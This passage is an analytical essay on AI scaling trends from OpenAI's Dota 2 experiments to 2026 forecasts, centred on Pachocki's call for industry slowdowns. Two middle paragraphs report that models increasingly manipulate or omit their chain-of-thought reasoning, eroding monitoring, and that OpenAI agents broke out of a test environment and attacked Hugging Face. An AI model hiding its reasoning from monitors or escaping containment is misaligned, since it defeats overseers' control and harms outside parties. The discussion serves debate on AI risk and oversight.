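Those trends support only limited predictions about game-playing agents. In OpenAI's small experiments with one-on-one Dota 2, each doubling of compute added about 1.6 rating points. A trillionfold increase is 40 doublings, which would add 64 points if the pattern held. The researchers suspected it would not, because their networks seemed to approach a maximum. Even if it did, the result would be a better Dota player, and the curve doesn't show when an agent would begin to understand the world outside the game. OmegaStar avoids this limit by learning many games, so its abilities depend on how well skills transfer from one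 game to another, which OpenAI never tested with Dota 2.

Kokotajlo's more recent forecasts use a software milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for it from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Unlike OmegaStar, this milestone refers to work that companies already pay for AI systems to do.

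### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

In September 2026 Pachocki, who helped lead the Dota work, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped it would become common for companies to slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

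His essay follows the five steps closely. He argues that progress comes from compute, that it could soon include AI systems that improve themselves, and that confidence in safety is not keeping up. Dota had helped convince him that scale works, but he traces his alarm to 2023, six years later, when OpenAI's first reasoning models convinced him of where scaling was leading. On the night those models showed promise, he and his colleague thought about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetime, and wondered how to warn others.

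His evidence for step 4 also comes from language models. OpenAI checks on its models mainly by reading their chain of thought. It tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

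Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, weeks before the essay, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki noted that the agents kept to a limit against tricking people but in other respects clearly went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. OpenAI Five could not have done anything comparable because it could act only inside the game.

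Kahn found Pachocki's reasoning somewhat circular. Pachocki considers defending against other AI systems the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, which makes more powerful AI the remedy for the dangers of powerful AI. OpenAI was also trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki says OpenAI has to work on this to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think greatly speeding up research is right for the field as a whole. His position is at least consistent if one company can't slow the others down by stopping alone. It also suits a company that wants to stay ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell how much weight each motive has.

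### Other influences and hindsight

People would probably have worried about fast progress in 2018 even if OpenAI had never worked on Dota 2, because several other developments raised the same concern. In Irpan's retelling, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Go programs, said that superhuman Go was about ten years away, and AlphaGo achieved it two years later. OpenAI also used AlphaGo Zero to calculate its 300,000-fold increase in compute.

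Language models probably shaped expectations of AI risk more than any game did. Gwern had admired the simplicity of OpenAI Five in June 2018, but two years later, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that GPT-3's continued gains from size surprised most people, "including myself". His surprise suggests that OpenAI Five had not settled the question of scale, even for one of its keenest followers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes short timelines becoming common in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, then a period of doubt, and then a new round of predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

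Safety writing also shaped expectations, partly by changing how people interpreted results they already knew about. Irpan put off reading an essay by Yudkowsky for years because he thought he knew what it said. In it, Yudkowsky suggested that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard everything is with their current tools, and forget that the tools will improve. When Irpan read the essay, this point persuaded him to shorten his AGI forecast by a few years.

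It is easy to exaggerate the role of Dota 2 in hindsight, because someone who believes in scaling today can find early signs of it everywhere. Even GPT-3 did not look decisive to most people at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that its paper met with "much scoffing" and that many considered it a waste of compute. Records from the time are a better guide than memories. The OpenAI emails of 2017 show that the company's leaders wanted far more compute while they were working on Dota, and "AI and compute" shows that by May 2018 OpenAI connected growth in compute with risk. Neither source cites the Dota bot as a reason for alarm. In "AI and compute", the bot is one point on a chart whose last and largest values come from DeepMind's board-game programs.

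### Accepting the results without alarm

Some people accept that scale matters but reject one of the later steps. Garfinkel doubted step 3, since the same growth in compute could mean that AI was further away. Sutton defended general methods that use more computation, but he doesn't believe that today's language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, paraphrased him as objecting that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. On this view, current methods lack an essential idea, however much companies spend on them. Amodei replies that training a model is partly like evolution, which also needed a great deal of experience before any person could learn quickly.

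Others have doubts about step 4. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that capabilities are improving exponentially, and perhaps faster now that AI helps to develop AI. It also finds that more capable models are better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. If that continued for long enough, scaling would solve part of the safety problem it creates. But the post calls the improvement insufficient because the stakes also rise with capability. Pachocki similarly considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but still wants the industry to slow down.
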